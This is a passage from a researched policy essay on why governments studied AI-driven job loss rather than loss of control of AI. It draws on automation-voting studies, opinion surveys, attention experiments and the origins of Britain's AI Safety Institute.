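The precedent is only moderately reassuring. The commission was right that automation would not cause mass unemployment in the following decade. Unemployment did average 8.5 percent in 1975, but economists generally blame the recession and the rise in oil prices. The commission did not try to predict what would happen when machines could do most of what people do, which was the concern of "The Triple Revolution" and of the reviewer with the horses. Neither Autor's article nor the blog post used the episode to examine why the government had studied one danger from machines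 and left out another.

### How much the comparison can prove

In both 1964 and 2016, the US government commissioned a serious study of machines and jobs, relied on labour statistics, looked about a decade ahead, and recommended training and better support for people out of work. Both times, well-known scientists had already warned in print about losing control of machines. This is good evidence that officials did not need the 47 percent estimate to concentrate on jobs, because they had done so without it in the 1960s, when AI was a small academic field.

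The commission is much weaker evidence that institutions were the reason governments focused on jobs. In the early 1960s millions of people were out of work and many experts blamed machines, so Congress was responding to a problem that voters could see. By late 2016 US unemployment was below 5 percent, and mass job loss from AI was only a forecast. The earlier case therefore also supports the simpler idea that governments deal with whatever is hurting people now. Loss of control over AI was remote in 1965 on almost any view, and officials would say the same about 2016. Few people were asking for action on it in either period. All three explanations predict that the commission would write about jobs, so we cannot tell from its work which is correct.

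The two cases are not really independent. Both involve the same country and Department of Labor, and economists in 2016 had learned how to think about automation from the earlier debate. A better test would cover several countries, including some where labour ministries were weak or the public was not yet worried about machines. Internal records would also help, as they would for 2016, by showing whether anyone proposed studying Wiener's argument.

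The US response to nuclear weapons counts against a rigid version of the institutional explanation. Washington had no body responsible for nuclear weapons before it built them, yet it created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961, after the bombing of Hiroshima had shown everyone how catastrophic the new danger was. The senators who wanted a commission on automation could likewise point to unemployed constituents, but Wiener and Good had only an argument.

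## Did automation move votes?

In the 2010s, unlike the 1960s, officials wrote mostly about job losses that had not happened yet, so voters' influence on those officials is less obvious. The institutional explanation relies partly on that influence, because it assumes politicians expected voters to reward them for acting on job loss but not for acting on loss of control of AI.

Researchers have since found that automation changed how some people voted, but this doesn't show that voters put jobs on the official agenda. Workers who lose out to robots may change their vote without connecting their troubles to robots, in which case politicians hear no demand to act on automation. Politicians can also respond to a worry they wrongly believe voters have. We therefore need separate evidence on whether automation changed votes, whether voters knew automation was the reason, and whether politicians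 acted because they thought voters cared.

### Robots and votes in western Europe

The most detailed evidence on votes comes from Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), whose *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* covers 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They examined whether people more exposed to industrial robots (programmable machines that weld, assemble and pack in factories) were more likely to vote for radical-right parties.

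A person's current job is a poor guide to exposure. Imagine a man who lost a well-paid job at a car plant to a robot and now works as a janitor in a fast-food restaurant. A measure based on his present job would give him a low score, although automation has already cost him a good job. The researchers instead estimated which jobs each person would probably have had before the robots arrived. They set out the formula in an earlier version, *We Were the Robots* (2019). In simplified notation it is:

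exposure = robot growth × (p₁θ₁ + p₂θ₂ + …)

Each *p* is the chance that someone of that age, sex, education and region would have worked in a particular occupation in the early 1990s. Each θ is a score for how easily machines could take over that occupation. Robot growth is the percentage increase in the country's stock of robots over the two years before the election.

Suppose there are only two occupations, assembly work with a score of 0.9 and care work with a score of 0.2. A man who left school early in a factory town might have had a 60 percent chance of assembly work and a 40 percent chance of care work, which makes the sum in brackets 0.62. A woman with a degree in the same town might have had a 10 percent chance of assembly work, which makes her sum 0.27. If the country's robot stock grew by 20 percent, his exposure is about 0.12 and hers is about 0.05. By the main estimate in the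 2019 version, that difference would make the man about 4 percentage points more likely than the woman to vote for the radical right.

The θ scores came from Frey and Osborne, so the doubts about the 47 percent estimate apply here too. In the 2019 version, the researchers also tried scores based on a 1997 survey that asked people how new technology would affect the number of jobs. Exposure was still linked to radical-right voting, but a typical difference in exposure was associated with about half as large a difference in voting.

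### Why the researchers used other countries' robots

Comparing robot adoption with votes could mislead. French firms might install many robots before an election because robots have become cheaper and better, or because a booming French economy has given them money to spend. If voters favour mainstream parties in good times, the boom will hide some of the robots' effect on support for the radical right.

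Firms in Germany and Sweden can buy the cheaper robots too, but a boom in France gives them little reason to do so. The researchers therefore used average robot growth in the other countries to predict growth in France, and related votes only to that predicted growth. Economists call the foreign average an *instrument*. It works only if foreign robots affect French votes through French robots alone. If German robots made German cars so cheap that French factories closed, the method would wrongly attribute an effect of trade to French robots.

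Using the instrument raised the estimated effect in the 2019 version by about 60 percent, as one would expect if booms had made the effect look smaller than it was. An instrument based on North American robots gave almost the same result.

Age, sex and education determine much of a person's exposure score, but they also affect voting for many other reasons, and the instrument does not correct for this. A man who left school early may support the radical right because of his views on immigration, whatever his exposure to automation. Anelli and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing people with similar occupations, basic values and opinions on gay rights, and the estimate fell by about a quarter. In the published version they report that an effect also remains when they account for nativism, cultural traditionalism and fear of losing status.

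The remaining effect is large. People at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th, according to Bocconi University, where all three researchers work. Average support in the sample was only about 5 percent. The comparison is between people in the same country and election, so it doesn't show how much of a party's national rise was due to robots.

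People more exposed to automation were also less likely to have a permanent contract and less satisfied with their government. In the 2019 version, the mainstream left lost support among them, even though left-wing parties offer more redistribution. PRI (2022) reports that automation pushed some voters towards the radical left, but the effect was only about a third as strong as on the right.

In 2019, Zhen Jie Im and colleagues found similar patterns in eleven countries. In *Automation, Culture, and Vote Choice* (2022), González-Rostani found them in thirteen and traced part of the effect to hostility towards immigrants and nostalgia for the past. However, all these studies use the European Social Survey, so their findings are not fully independent.

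### Did robots elect Donald Trump?

Carl Benedikt Frey, who helped produce the 47 percent estimate, also led the best-known American study, *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018). It compared the Republican share of the vote in 2012 and 2016 across 3,108 US counties. It estimated each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and the number of robots each industry had added nationwide between 2011 and 2015.

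Counties with more exposure to automation swung further towards Trump. In a simple comparison, each additional unit of exposure was associated with a further swing of about 2 percentage points. The estimate fell to about 0.5 points when the researchers accounted for demographics, manufacturing and Chinese imports and compared only counties in the same state. It rose to 1.3 points when they used an instrument based on where industries were located in 1980.

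They then used the 1.3 figure to estimate what the election result would have been if exposure had grown less beforehand. The table shows Trump's lead in the three states where the winner would have changed. A minus sign means Clinton would have won.

| | Actual result | 10 percent less exposure | 75 percent less | 95 percent less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.22 points | −0.20 | −2.92 | −3.75 |
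| Wisconsin | 0.76 | 0.66 | −0.05 | −0.26 |
| Pennsylvania | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| Trump's electoral votes | 306 | 290 | 280 | 260 |

A candidate needs 270 electoral votes, so Clinton wins only in the last column, and only because she takes Pennsylvania by a hundredth of a percentage point, a few hundred votes out of about six million. If the true effect were even slightly smaller than 1.3, Trump would still have won. With the 0.5 figure, only Michigan would have switched to Clinton.

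Frey and colleagues tried a second instrument, based on European robot use, but it predicted American robot use too poorly to be much help. With all the controls included, it gave an estimate of 6.8, with a margin of error wide enough to include zero. The calculation also assumes that nothing else would have changed. Without robots, some factories might have closed or moved abroad, which probably would not have helped Clinton. The three states were also so close that almost anything that moved a few votes could be called decisive. The county comparisons are decent evidence that robots helped Trump somewhat, but poor evidence that they won him the presidency.

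### Whom voters blamed

Frey and colleagues point out that Trump "barely mentioned technology at all" during the campaign. He talked about trade and immigration, and many voters at risk from automation seem to have thought about their problems in those terms.

*Misattributed blame?* (Wu, 2021) used a 2016 national survey in which Americans described their work in their own words. The study matched about 2,650 descriptions to official occupations and gave each its Oxford automation score. People in occupations at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free-trade agreements and to want less immigration. Accounting for education, party and attitudes to other ethnic groups roughly halved the link. The link also held among people whose own jobs could not easily move abroad.

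The survey also asked people to name the most important problem facing the country. Of 3,650 answers, three mentioned automation or technology.

The same pattern appears in Europe. Buzzelli (2023), in *Automation, Globalization and the (Mis)perception of Risks*, surveyed about 15,000 people in six countries and found that those more exposed to automation were more afraid of migrants. Buzzelli also cites the political scientist Diana Mutz, who found in 2021 that people overestimate how many layoffs are due to globalisation and overlook those due to automation.

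Baobao Zhang, then a political scientist at MIT, ran three experiments to test whether telling people about automation would change their political views. The information changed how serious they thought the threat from automation was. But it did not make them less opposed to globalisation or more willing to support policies that prepare workers for new technology, according to a summary from the Berkman Klein Center (2019). Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reported that their views on immigration did not change either.

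Experiments have had mixed results. *Workers' Responses to the Threat of Automation*, a column reposted by Naked Capitalism in 2023, describes an experiment in which fear of automation made workers want higher taxes and more redistribution. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) suggest why results could differ. When they gave Americans and Germans scientific information about automation, people's policy demands moved in opposite directions depending on their prior beliefs, so an average effect near zero can hide real changes in opinion.

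It is also debatable whether people who blame immigrants are always mistaken about the cause. González-Rostani argues that people have good reason to feel threatened when jobs are scarce. Someone who loses a factory job to a robot and applies for warehouse work competes with the other applicants, some of whom may be immigrants. That person may know the robot caused the job loss and still vote on immigration. A politician would hear a demand about borders whether or not the voter was mistaken about the cause.

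### Worried when asked

Direct survey questions about robots give a very different impression. In a 2017 Eurobarometer, a poll for the European Commission, 72 percent of Europeans agreed that robots and AI steal people's jobs, according to González-Rostani. In an American survey from the same year, 85 percent favoured limiting machines to dangerous jobs.

People worry less about their own jobs than about employment overall. In the Eurobarometer, 44 percent thought a machine could do at least part of their own job. Arntz and colleagues found that a majority saw automation as a major threat to overall employment, while about a quarter worried about their own prospects. Workers' fears rose only a little even where robots were spreading. In Norway, *Automation, workers' skills and job satisfaction* found that a typical increase in robot exposure made a worker 2.6 percent more likely to fear replacement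 by a machine.

Some people who were out of work blamed technology. Frey and colleagues cite a 2014 survey of Americans aged 25 to 54 who were not working but could have been. Respondents could pick several reasons for not working from a list, and 35 percent picked technology replacing jobs, slightly more than the 32 percent who picked jobs going overseas.

In 2018 Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans for GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, and asked them to rate 13 problems that AI might cause. Respondents rated surveillance, fake content online, cyberattacks and data privacy highest, ahead of unemployment. Zhang and Dafoe also found that people associated "AI" and "automation" with different products, so surveys about one are not quite interchangeable with surveys about the other.

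The public was therefore worried about automation when somebody raised it, but very few people raised it themselves, and it was not clearly the AI problem they cared about most. The surveys also give little sign that people wanted a particular policy. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2021) found that most people thought new technology at work was good on balance. Those who were concerned wanted to slow technology down, but were hardly more likely than others to want compensation for workers. Governments usually offered training programmes, which neither slowed technology down nor compensated workers.

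### What politicians believed

In 2016 the main American campaigns seem to have decided that automation did not deserve much attention. Clinton was the only major presidential candidate who acknowledged the problem, according to Wu, and her campaign website mentioned it six times in the whole election cycle. Trump's senior advisers rejected the idea that automation had caused the decline in manufacturing jobs.

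In her 2017 memoir *What Happened*, Clinton wrote that she came home from every trip to Silicon Valley more alarmed about AI, and that her staff "lived in fear" that she would start talking about the rise of the robots at some town hall in Iowa. "Maybe I should have," she added. Manning quotes the passage in *Hillary Clinton Says She Should Have Addressed 'Rise of the Robots'*.

She was worried about jobs, and wrote that self-driving cars could displace millions of truckers and taxi drivers. After the election she said the country was "totally unprepared" for job losses on that scale, The Daily Dot reported. But the remark about her staff comes just after she cites warnings that AI could threaten humanity's existence and asks whether any film about machines that think for themselves ends well. Her aides may have worried more that she would sound like a science-fiction fan than that she would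 bore people by discussing retraining. Either way, they apparently thought talk of robots would lose her votes. This is one losing candidate's partly joking recollection, but it suggests that electoral pressure discouraged her from discussing either risk.

Wu suggests that candidates might prefer to talk about trade because they can promise a border wall or a tariff but have no equally simple promise to make about automation. Voters also like most of what they get from technology. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) add that nationalist voters have no doubts about opposing foreign goods but are torn over domestic automation, which eliminates factory jobs while making the country less dependent on imports.

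The dates also make it unlikely that evidence of lost votes persuaded officials to write about jobs. Germany's labour ministry opened its consultation in April 2015. The White House asked for its automation report in October 2016, before the election that automation supposedly decided, and Obama could not run again. Frey and his co-authors did not publish a first version of their study until October 2017, and the European studies came later.

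Officials could have sensed the discontent without reading any studies. Obama said most people worried about being replaced at work, and Mady Delvaux told the European Parliament that many of her fellow citizens were very concerned. The Eurobarometer suggests they were right. The belief that voters were worried can explain why a politician brings up jobs in an interview or a debate. It explains less well why economists and labour ministries wrote hundreds of pages on the subject, especially when the candidates with most to gain from it avoided it. If institutions shaped the official focus on jobs, they probably did so more through ministries and statistics than through fear of voters.

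### From robots to AI

Nearly all the voting studies are about factory robots, while the official documents were about AI. More recent research covers AI, but most of it measures opinions and speeches rather than votes.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among people who had read no political message, 66 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene, and 45 percent said they would sign a petition on the subject. These answers suggest that many voters might support a party that took up the issue.

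The researchers then showed other people a fictional politician's statement about AI and automation. A pessimistic statement, which promised to protect workers, raised the share who wanted intervention by nearly 7 points. But it did not make people more willing to sign a petition, and optimistic or balanced statements made them less willing, by about 3 points. In the whole sample, about 3 percent signed a real petition online. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties hesitate to take up the subject. They also cite a 2024 study by Borwein and others, in which candidates who promised to protect workers gained less support when job losses came from automation and AI than when they came from offshoring.

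In October 2025 the US senator Bernie Sanders released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade, and he later proposed a halt to new AI data centres. Few politicians give the subject this much attention. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) examined 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Members talked about AI and work more each year, but even in 2026 the subject came up in less than 1 percent of speeches.

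Of the responses members proposed, 55 percent were about investing in AI or helping firms adopt it, 21 percent were about training, and only 2 percent were about compensating people who lose out. The radical left was the clearest advocate of restricting AI at work. Radical-right parties, which had gained votes from workers exposed to robots, mostly sided with conservatives and liberals in promoting AI.

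## Does attention to one AI risk reduce attention to another?

Parliaments that spend so little time on AI and work have plenty left for the risk of losing control of AI. But job loss could still have crowded out that risk if a government gave AI only a little attention, such as one committee, a few officials and a chapter in a strategy, and job loss took up most of it.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran the best-known experiments on whether AI risks compete for attention. They tested the complaint, made by critics in 2023, that talk of extinction was distracting people from the harm AI was already doing.

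### Experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

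Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. In the second, they rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. The third study used all three questions.

The table shows how the existential headlines changed average ratings. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and with that many tests some results will look significant by chance. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for this.

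| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28* | Not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but mostly left their concern about immediate harms unchanged or slightly higher. The exception was a fall of 0.42 points in this concern in the second study, which narrowly missed significance after correction and was not reproduced in the larger third study. Job losses, bias and misinformation were among the harms that worried people most, even after they had read about extinction.

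Hoes concluded in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

### Why the result is only indirect evidence

The crowding-out view is that attention to jobs reduces concern about catastrophe. This could be true even if attention to catastrophe doesn't reduce concern about jobs. Most people know what losing a job would mean, and five headlines about extinction are unlikely to make them forget it. Participants thought existential risks were less likely than immediate ones, so their concern about existential risks may be easier to displace.

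The experiments could help answer this, because one group read only about immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi report the effects of the existential headlines, but not whether the immediate ones lowered concern about catastrophe. They have put their data online, so somebody could check, though immediate harms include much besides job loss.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) provide slightly more direct evidence. They tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about nearby harms such as lost jobs or damage to mental health. If so, worry about jobs can add to worry about AI in general. But someone can worry a great deal about AI without thinking about loss of control.

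Governments also have to divide limited resources among risks, whereas a survey respondent can rate every danger ten out of ten. A committee that spends four of its six free afternoons on jobs has two left for all the other risks.

Research on the Covid-19 pandemic suggests that the difference between worry and attention matters. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) compared the idea that people have a limited capacity for worry with the idea that their attention is limited. It found that as people paid more attention to Covid, they paid less to climate change but did not worry about it less. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* found that Twitter users discussed climate change less when Covid cases and deaths were higher. The paper treats this as support for limited worry, but tweets record what people are talking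 about, so the finding fits limited attention at least as well.

If AI is similar, Hoes and Gilardi measured something that doesn't easily run out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review by Freire, Nahon and colleagues, concludes in passing that the experiments count against a simple form of distraction in individuals. It adds that they leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention, which are what the crowding-out view is about.

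### How much a government can attend to at once

Political scientists have long thought that official attention is scarce. In *The Politics of Attention*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argue that American policymakers have far more information than they can use, so their main difficulty is choosing which problems to take up. Attention to one problem "almost always consumes precious agenda space". A warning that would lead to action in a quiet year may therefore have no effect in a busy one, even though nobody has decided that it matters less.

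This supports the crowding-out view, because concern about jobs could have displaced concern about loss of control without any official intending it. But Jones and Baumgartner also point out that institutions handle many issues in parallel. Most issues stay with specialists most of the time, and specialists on pesticides can keep working while other people deal with nuclear power. Issues compete most for attention when they reach the president or a whole legislature. In *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress*, Lewallen (2024) uses the term "serial shift" for Congress's move from handling many issues at once in its committees to handling one at a time when it has to decide.

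Before 2023 few governments had done enough about either danger for the two to compete for attention. In the White House in 2016, the science council's AI subcommittee considered General AI while a separate group studied the economy, so the economists' worries about truck drivers did not take up the subcommittee's time. Germany's labour ministry would hardly have turned to loss of control if it had cancelled Work 4.0. Competition was more likely where the same people dealt with both dangers in one text, as in the European Parliament's robotics resolution. Even there, members who wanted to keep one warning tended to want the other too.

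Governments also had room in their documents for more risks. Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues found that governments' texts on AI ethics typically covered well over a dozen topics, so a government could easily have added a paragraph on AGI. A shortage of attention more plausibly explains why a government would leave a danger out of its budget than why it would leave one out of its strategy.

Congress's total attention to AI was also growing quickly. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), 173 pieces of legislation in the 2019–2020 Congress were about AI or mentioned it, as did 70 reports commissioned by congressional committees and 243 published by the Congressional Research Service. Together these came to more than three times the previous Congress's total. When total attention grows this fast, one AI topic can get more of it without any other getting less.

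Attention to one danger of a technology can increase attention to others. Jones and Baumgartner describe how Americans in the 1950s saw nuclear power mainly as progress, but by the 1960s had come to associate it with environmental damage, unsafe workplaces and the spread of nuclear weapons. Opponents of nuclear power had worked to change its whole image, and several dangers became prominent as it changed. In the 2010s, few people were making a similar effort to draw attention to the risk of losing control of AI.

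In line with the institutional explanation, Sevenans, Walgrave and Epping argue in *What draws political elites' attention and why* that information has to be "institutionally applicable" as well as accessible to get politicians' attention. This is one reason members of the public are poor stand-ins for officials in experiments. It also means that removing job loss from the agenda might have done little to draw attention to loss of control.

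### An official warning about crowding out

In October 2023 the US National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) raised a concern about crowding out, but in the opposite direction from the one the crowding-out view describes. Congress had created NAIAC to advise the president, and its members come from industry, universities and civil society. NAIAC's two-sentence *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023) warns that arguments about existential risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks of AI" and should not crowd out discussion of AI's benefits.

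NAIAC offered no evidence that either thing had happened, and did not mention jobs. The statement shows that the advisers thought attention might be limited, and that talk of extinction was by then prominent enough for them to want to contain it. At least one major document addressed both kinds of risk. The executive order that President Biden signed at the end of the same month covered displaced workers and safety tests for the most powerful models.

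Missing out on AI's benefits was the problem that came up most often in the US documents from 2016 to 2020 that Daniel Schiff examined. If something did crowd out attention to loss of control in those years, AI's economic promise is a more likely cause than concern about unemployment.

### Did talk of jobs fall when talk of catastrophe rose?

In the parliaments that Chueri and Törnberg studied, the share of speeches that discussed AI or automation in connection with work tripled between 2023 and the first four months of 2026, from about 19 in every 10,000 to 57. The share about other aspects of AI or automation also rose, from about 87 to 113.

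So members kept talking about jobs in the years when governments were setting up bodies for catastrophic risk. But the study does not count speeches about catastrophe separately, and they may have become more or less common within that remainder. It also begins in January 2023, after ChatGPT's release, so it does not cover the period when attention to job loss supposedly crowded out other risks.

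Britain has a longer record. *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis*, from Reimagine ADM, a research project on AI and public values, covers 1,025 speeches that mentioned AI between 2015 and July 2022, and 501 from debates with AI in their titles between December 2022 and April 2024. The project looked for words that were unusually common in each year compared with the whole collection. Automation stood out in 2017, healthcare and data in 2018, Covid in 2020 and defence in 2021. A group of speeches about AI's risks appeared only in the later set, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit.

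Automation therefore lost its prominence in British debates about five years before catastrophic risk gained any. If attention to job loss had been keeping catastrophic risk out, members would most likely have begun discussing it in 2018, but they talked about hospitals instead. This is decent evidence that job loss did not crowd out catastrophic risk in Britain, though the method is rough. Members may have discussed automation as often in 2018 as in 2017 without it standing out, and the project collected the two sets of speeches differently.

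Counting hearings by title can miss discussion of both unemployment and catastrophe. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six US Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Three had general titles about rules, principles and legislation. The others covered journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. No title mentions unemployment or catastrophe, although Senator Blumenthal asked Sam Altman about jobs at the first hearing.

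Blumenthal is a small piece of evidence that politicians can worry about both job loss and AI safety. *What Washington Says About AGI* used one AI model to collect public statements by every member of Congress and another to score them. It found only about 20 members who took AGI seriously. They included Blumenthal and Bernie Sanders, another senator who has warned about job losses, and both also appeared worried about safety. Senator Chris Murphy was somewhat worried about safety but more focused on job loss. The scores are noisy and come from a single point in time. Most members who discussed AI had competition with China in mind, which also suggests that job loss was not the main thing drawing their attention away from safety.

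### What better counts could show

None of these sources tracks job loss and loss of control separately from 2013 onwards. A series that did would need to record the number of speeches on each risk as well as their share. Suppose a parliament has 100 speeches on AI one year, 40 of them about jobs, and 300 the next year, 60 of them about jobs. The share about jobs has halved from 40 to 20 percent, which would look like crowding out to someone who saw only the shares, even though members gave more speeches about jobs than before.

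Attention to job loss probably crowded out attention to loss of control if a committee talked less about loss of control after a local event, such as the publication of a national version of the 47 percent estimate, pushed job loss up its agenda. Similar committees elsewhere should show no such fall, and the committee should return to loss of control once interest in jobs faded. If attention to job loss instead made loss of control easier to take up, members who had spoken about automation before 2023 should have been among the first to raise it. If it did neither, talk of loss of control should have jumped after ChatGPT by about the same amount in parliaments that had spent years on jobs as in those that had not.

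Even good counts of mentions might miss crowding out before 2023, because officials mentioned loss of control so rarely that the number could hardly fall. A committee that never discussed loss of control would have the same record whether job loss had displaced it or nobody had suggested it. Lists of hearings that members requested and chairs turned down would help distinguish the two cases.

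## Where the catastrophic-risk bodies of 2021 to 2023 came from

A new government body needs a parent department, staff, money and usually some legal power. Most of these are on the public record, so they are easier to trace than government attention. If the groundwork view is right, some of the offices, people, funds or powers behind the catastrophic-risk bodies should have come from earlier work on AI and jobs. Britain and the United States are the obvious places to look, because each launched an institute for testing advanced AI in November 2023.

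Business and labour ministries both deal with the economy, but a business ministry mostly tries to help companies grow, while a labour ministry looks after people who work or want to work. If a safety institute came out of a business ministry, economic policy would have partly shaped it, but fear of unemployment might not have.

### An office for growing an industry

British politicians hardly noticed when Google bought the London AI company DeepMind in 2014. The AI Now Institute found one mention of the company in that year's parliamentary record, in a House of Lords debate on research spending.

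The government became more interested in 2017, when it asked the computer scientist Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti, who ran an AI company, how Britain could expand its AI industry. They recommended more training, easier access to data and a council of experts. The University of Birmingham traces the 2021 national strategy to their review.

In April 2018 the government and the AI industry agreed a "sector deal" worth nearly £1 billion. Under the deal, ministers set up the Office for AI to run AI policy across government, and the AI Council, whose members came from companies, universities and public bodies. The digital and business departments shared responsibility for AI policy.

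Those two departments also dealt with automation. In the UK's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), ministers wrote that the digital, business, education and local government departments were responsible for planning for its effects. They estimated that 7.5 percent of jobs were at high risk of automation, expected AI to create more jobs than it displaced, and offered training. Officials working on AI and those working on job loss therefore sometimes had the same ministers, which is the best British evidence that work on job loss contributed to the catastrophic-risk bodies.

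But the Office for AI's own labour market research, published in 2021, was about companies that could not find enough people with AI skills. More than half of the firms surveyed had no women among their AI staff, and two-thirds expected to need more AI skills within a year. Officials who did this research would have learned a lot about the AI industry but little about displaced workers.

### Who wrote the sentence about AGI?

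In September 2021 the UK government said in its national AI strategy that it took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. The Office for AI, a body created to promote the AI industry, published the strategy without naming its drafters.

Kwasi Kwarteng and Nadine Dorries, the two cabinet ministers who signed the foreword, are unlikely to have been behind it. They wrote there about growth, prosperity and innovation, and Dorries had run the digital department for only a week.

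The strategy's links are more helpful, because they show that whoever drafted an earlier passage on AGI had been reading work by extinction-risk researchers and the security services. Beside that passage, officials linked to a 2016 article in *MIT Technology Review* titled "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence". Allan Dafoe, who later founded GovAI, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote it in defence of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Officials also linked to a page on AI from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

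Some of those researchers had access to the centre of government. Three months before the strategy, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, published *Future Proof* (Ord and Mercer, 2021), a report on how Britain should prepare for them. According to the report, one of its lead authors, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, had already advised the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office. The report called for closer tracking of AI progress, more technical expertise in government and more research on AI safety. In the strategy, officials promised to monitor progress more precisely, evaluate the government's technical expertise and support safety through research on AI theory.

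Supporters of the think tank have credited it with the passage on AGI. The similarities make that plausible, though officials may have heard the same ideas elsewhere. British researchers on extinction risk had been making these proposals for years, and the AI Council had surveyed people working in AI while the strategy was being prepared. Drafts or emails from the Office for AI could settle this. The available evidence points to extinction-risk researchers, with some interest from the security services, and none of it points to anyone who worked on unemployment.

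### What followed the sentence

The strategy made several promises about catastrophic risk. The Office for AI would coordinate work across departments to assess long-term risks. Within about six months, the government would set up teams to look ahead for safety problems. It would also work with defence officials, security officials and leading researchers on preventing catastrophes.

In a joint statement, Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at the Oxford and Cambridge centres for research on such risks, welcomed these promises and said the government "must now back up these commitments with required funding". In the strategy, officials counted more than £2.3 billion of public spending on AI since 2014, but none of the examples they gave, which included health, driverless vehicles and doctoral training, was about catastrophic risk.

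Officials had promised to publish a white paper on regulation in early 2022, but it did not appear until March 2023. It mentions existential risk from AGI only as an example of an unlikely but high-impact risk.

The strategy led to a review of Britain's computing needs, and the government later gave its safety institute priority access to new public supercomputers. The institute therefore benefited from earlier AI policy, although that policy was meant to help scientists and companies.

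### The taskforce and Bletchley

The British government began funding work on catastrophic risk after ChatGPT came out. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that in early 2023 the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became the AI Safety Institute. A foundation model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a large AI system that people can adapt to many tasks. Ministers at first wanted the taskforce to help Britain build and adopt these models as well as make them safe. They modelled it on the taskforce that had bought Covid vaccines. It belonged to a new science and technology department, which had taken over the Office for AI.

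That June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chose as chairman Ian Hogarth, an investor who had recently written an essay urging companies to slow the race to "God-like AI". Hogarth reported in September that the department had only one full-time researcher working on the most advanced AI when he arrived. He recruited from universities and AI companies. His advisory board included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, the head of GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser, but no labour economist or trade unionist.

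Years of work on automation do not seem to have given the government a stock of experts for the taskforce, since Hogarth found only one. The technical staff, who made the taskforce unusual, came from outside government. Officials with experience of skills policy may have joined in administrative jobs, and staff lists could show how many did.

Some people who had worked on the older industrial policy did take part in the debate. A subgroup of the AI Council, led by the Cambridge professor Neil Lawrence, wrote a briefing on how Britain could lead in foundation models. Its members included Wendy Hall, who had co-written the 2017 industry review, and Marc Warner, who ran an AI company and told the BBC in mid-2023 that governments might eventually have to ban AGI. People appointed to help an industry grow had learned enough about AI to worry about where it was going. This fits the groundwork view,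 except that the process began with growth rather than jobs. The government wound up the AI Council in 2023.

Science advisers also pressed for a public body. James Phillips, a former special adviser to the prime minister on science and technology, co-wrote a June 2023 report that Tony Blair and William Hague put their names to. The report, Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues' *A New National Purpose* (2023), proposed a national laboratory to work with companies and other countries on safe AI. Phillips later wrote in *The Spectator* that the taskforce should argue for "kill switches" to stop advanced models from escaping.

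At the Bletchley Park summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute there. It could test models only if companies agreed to hand them over, because Parliament had passed no law requiring companies to do so.

Trade unions were mostly left out of the Bletchley summit. Two days before it began, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the main British and American union federations, complained to Sunak in an open letter that he had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. Their complaint suggests that the summit did not come out of labour politics.

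### The American line

In 2016 the White House left General AI to its science council and automation to its economists. The research plan accompanying the council's October report listed safety as one of seven priorities.

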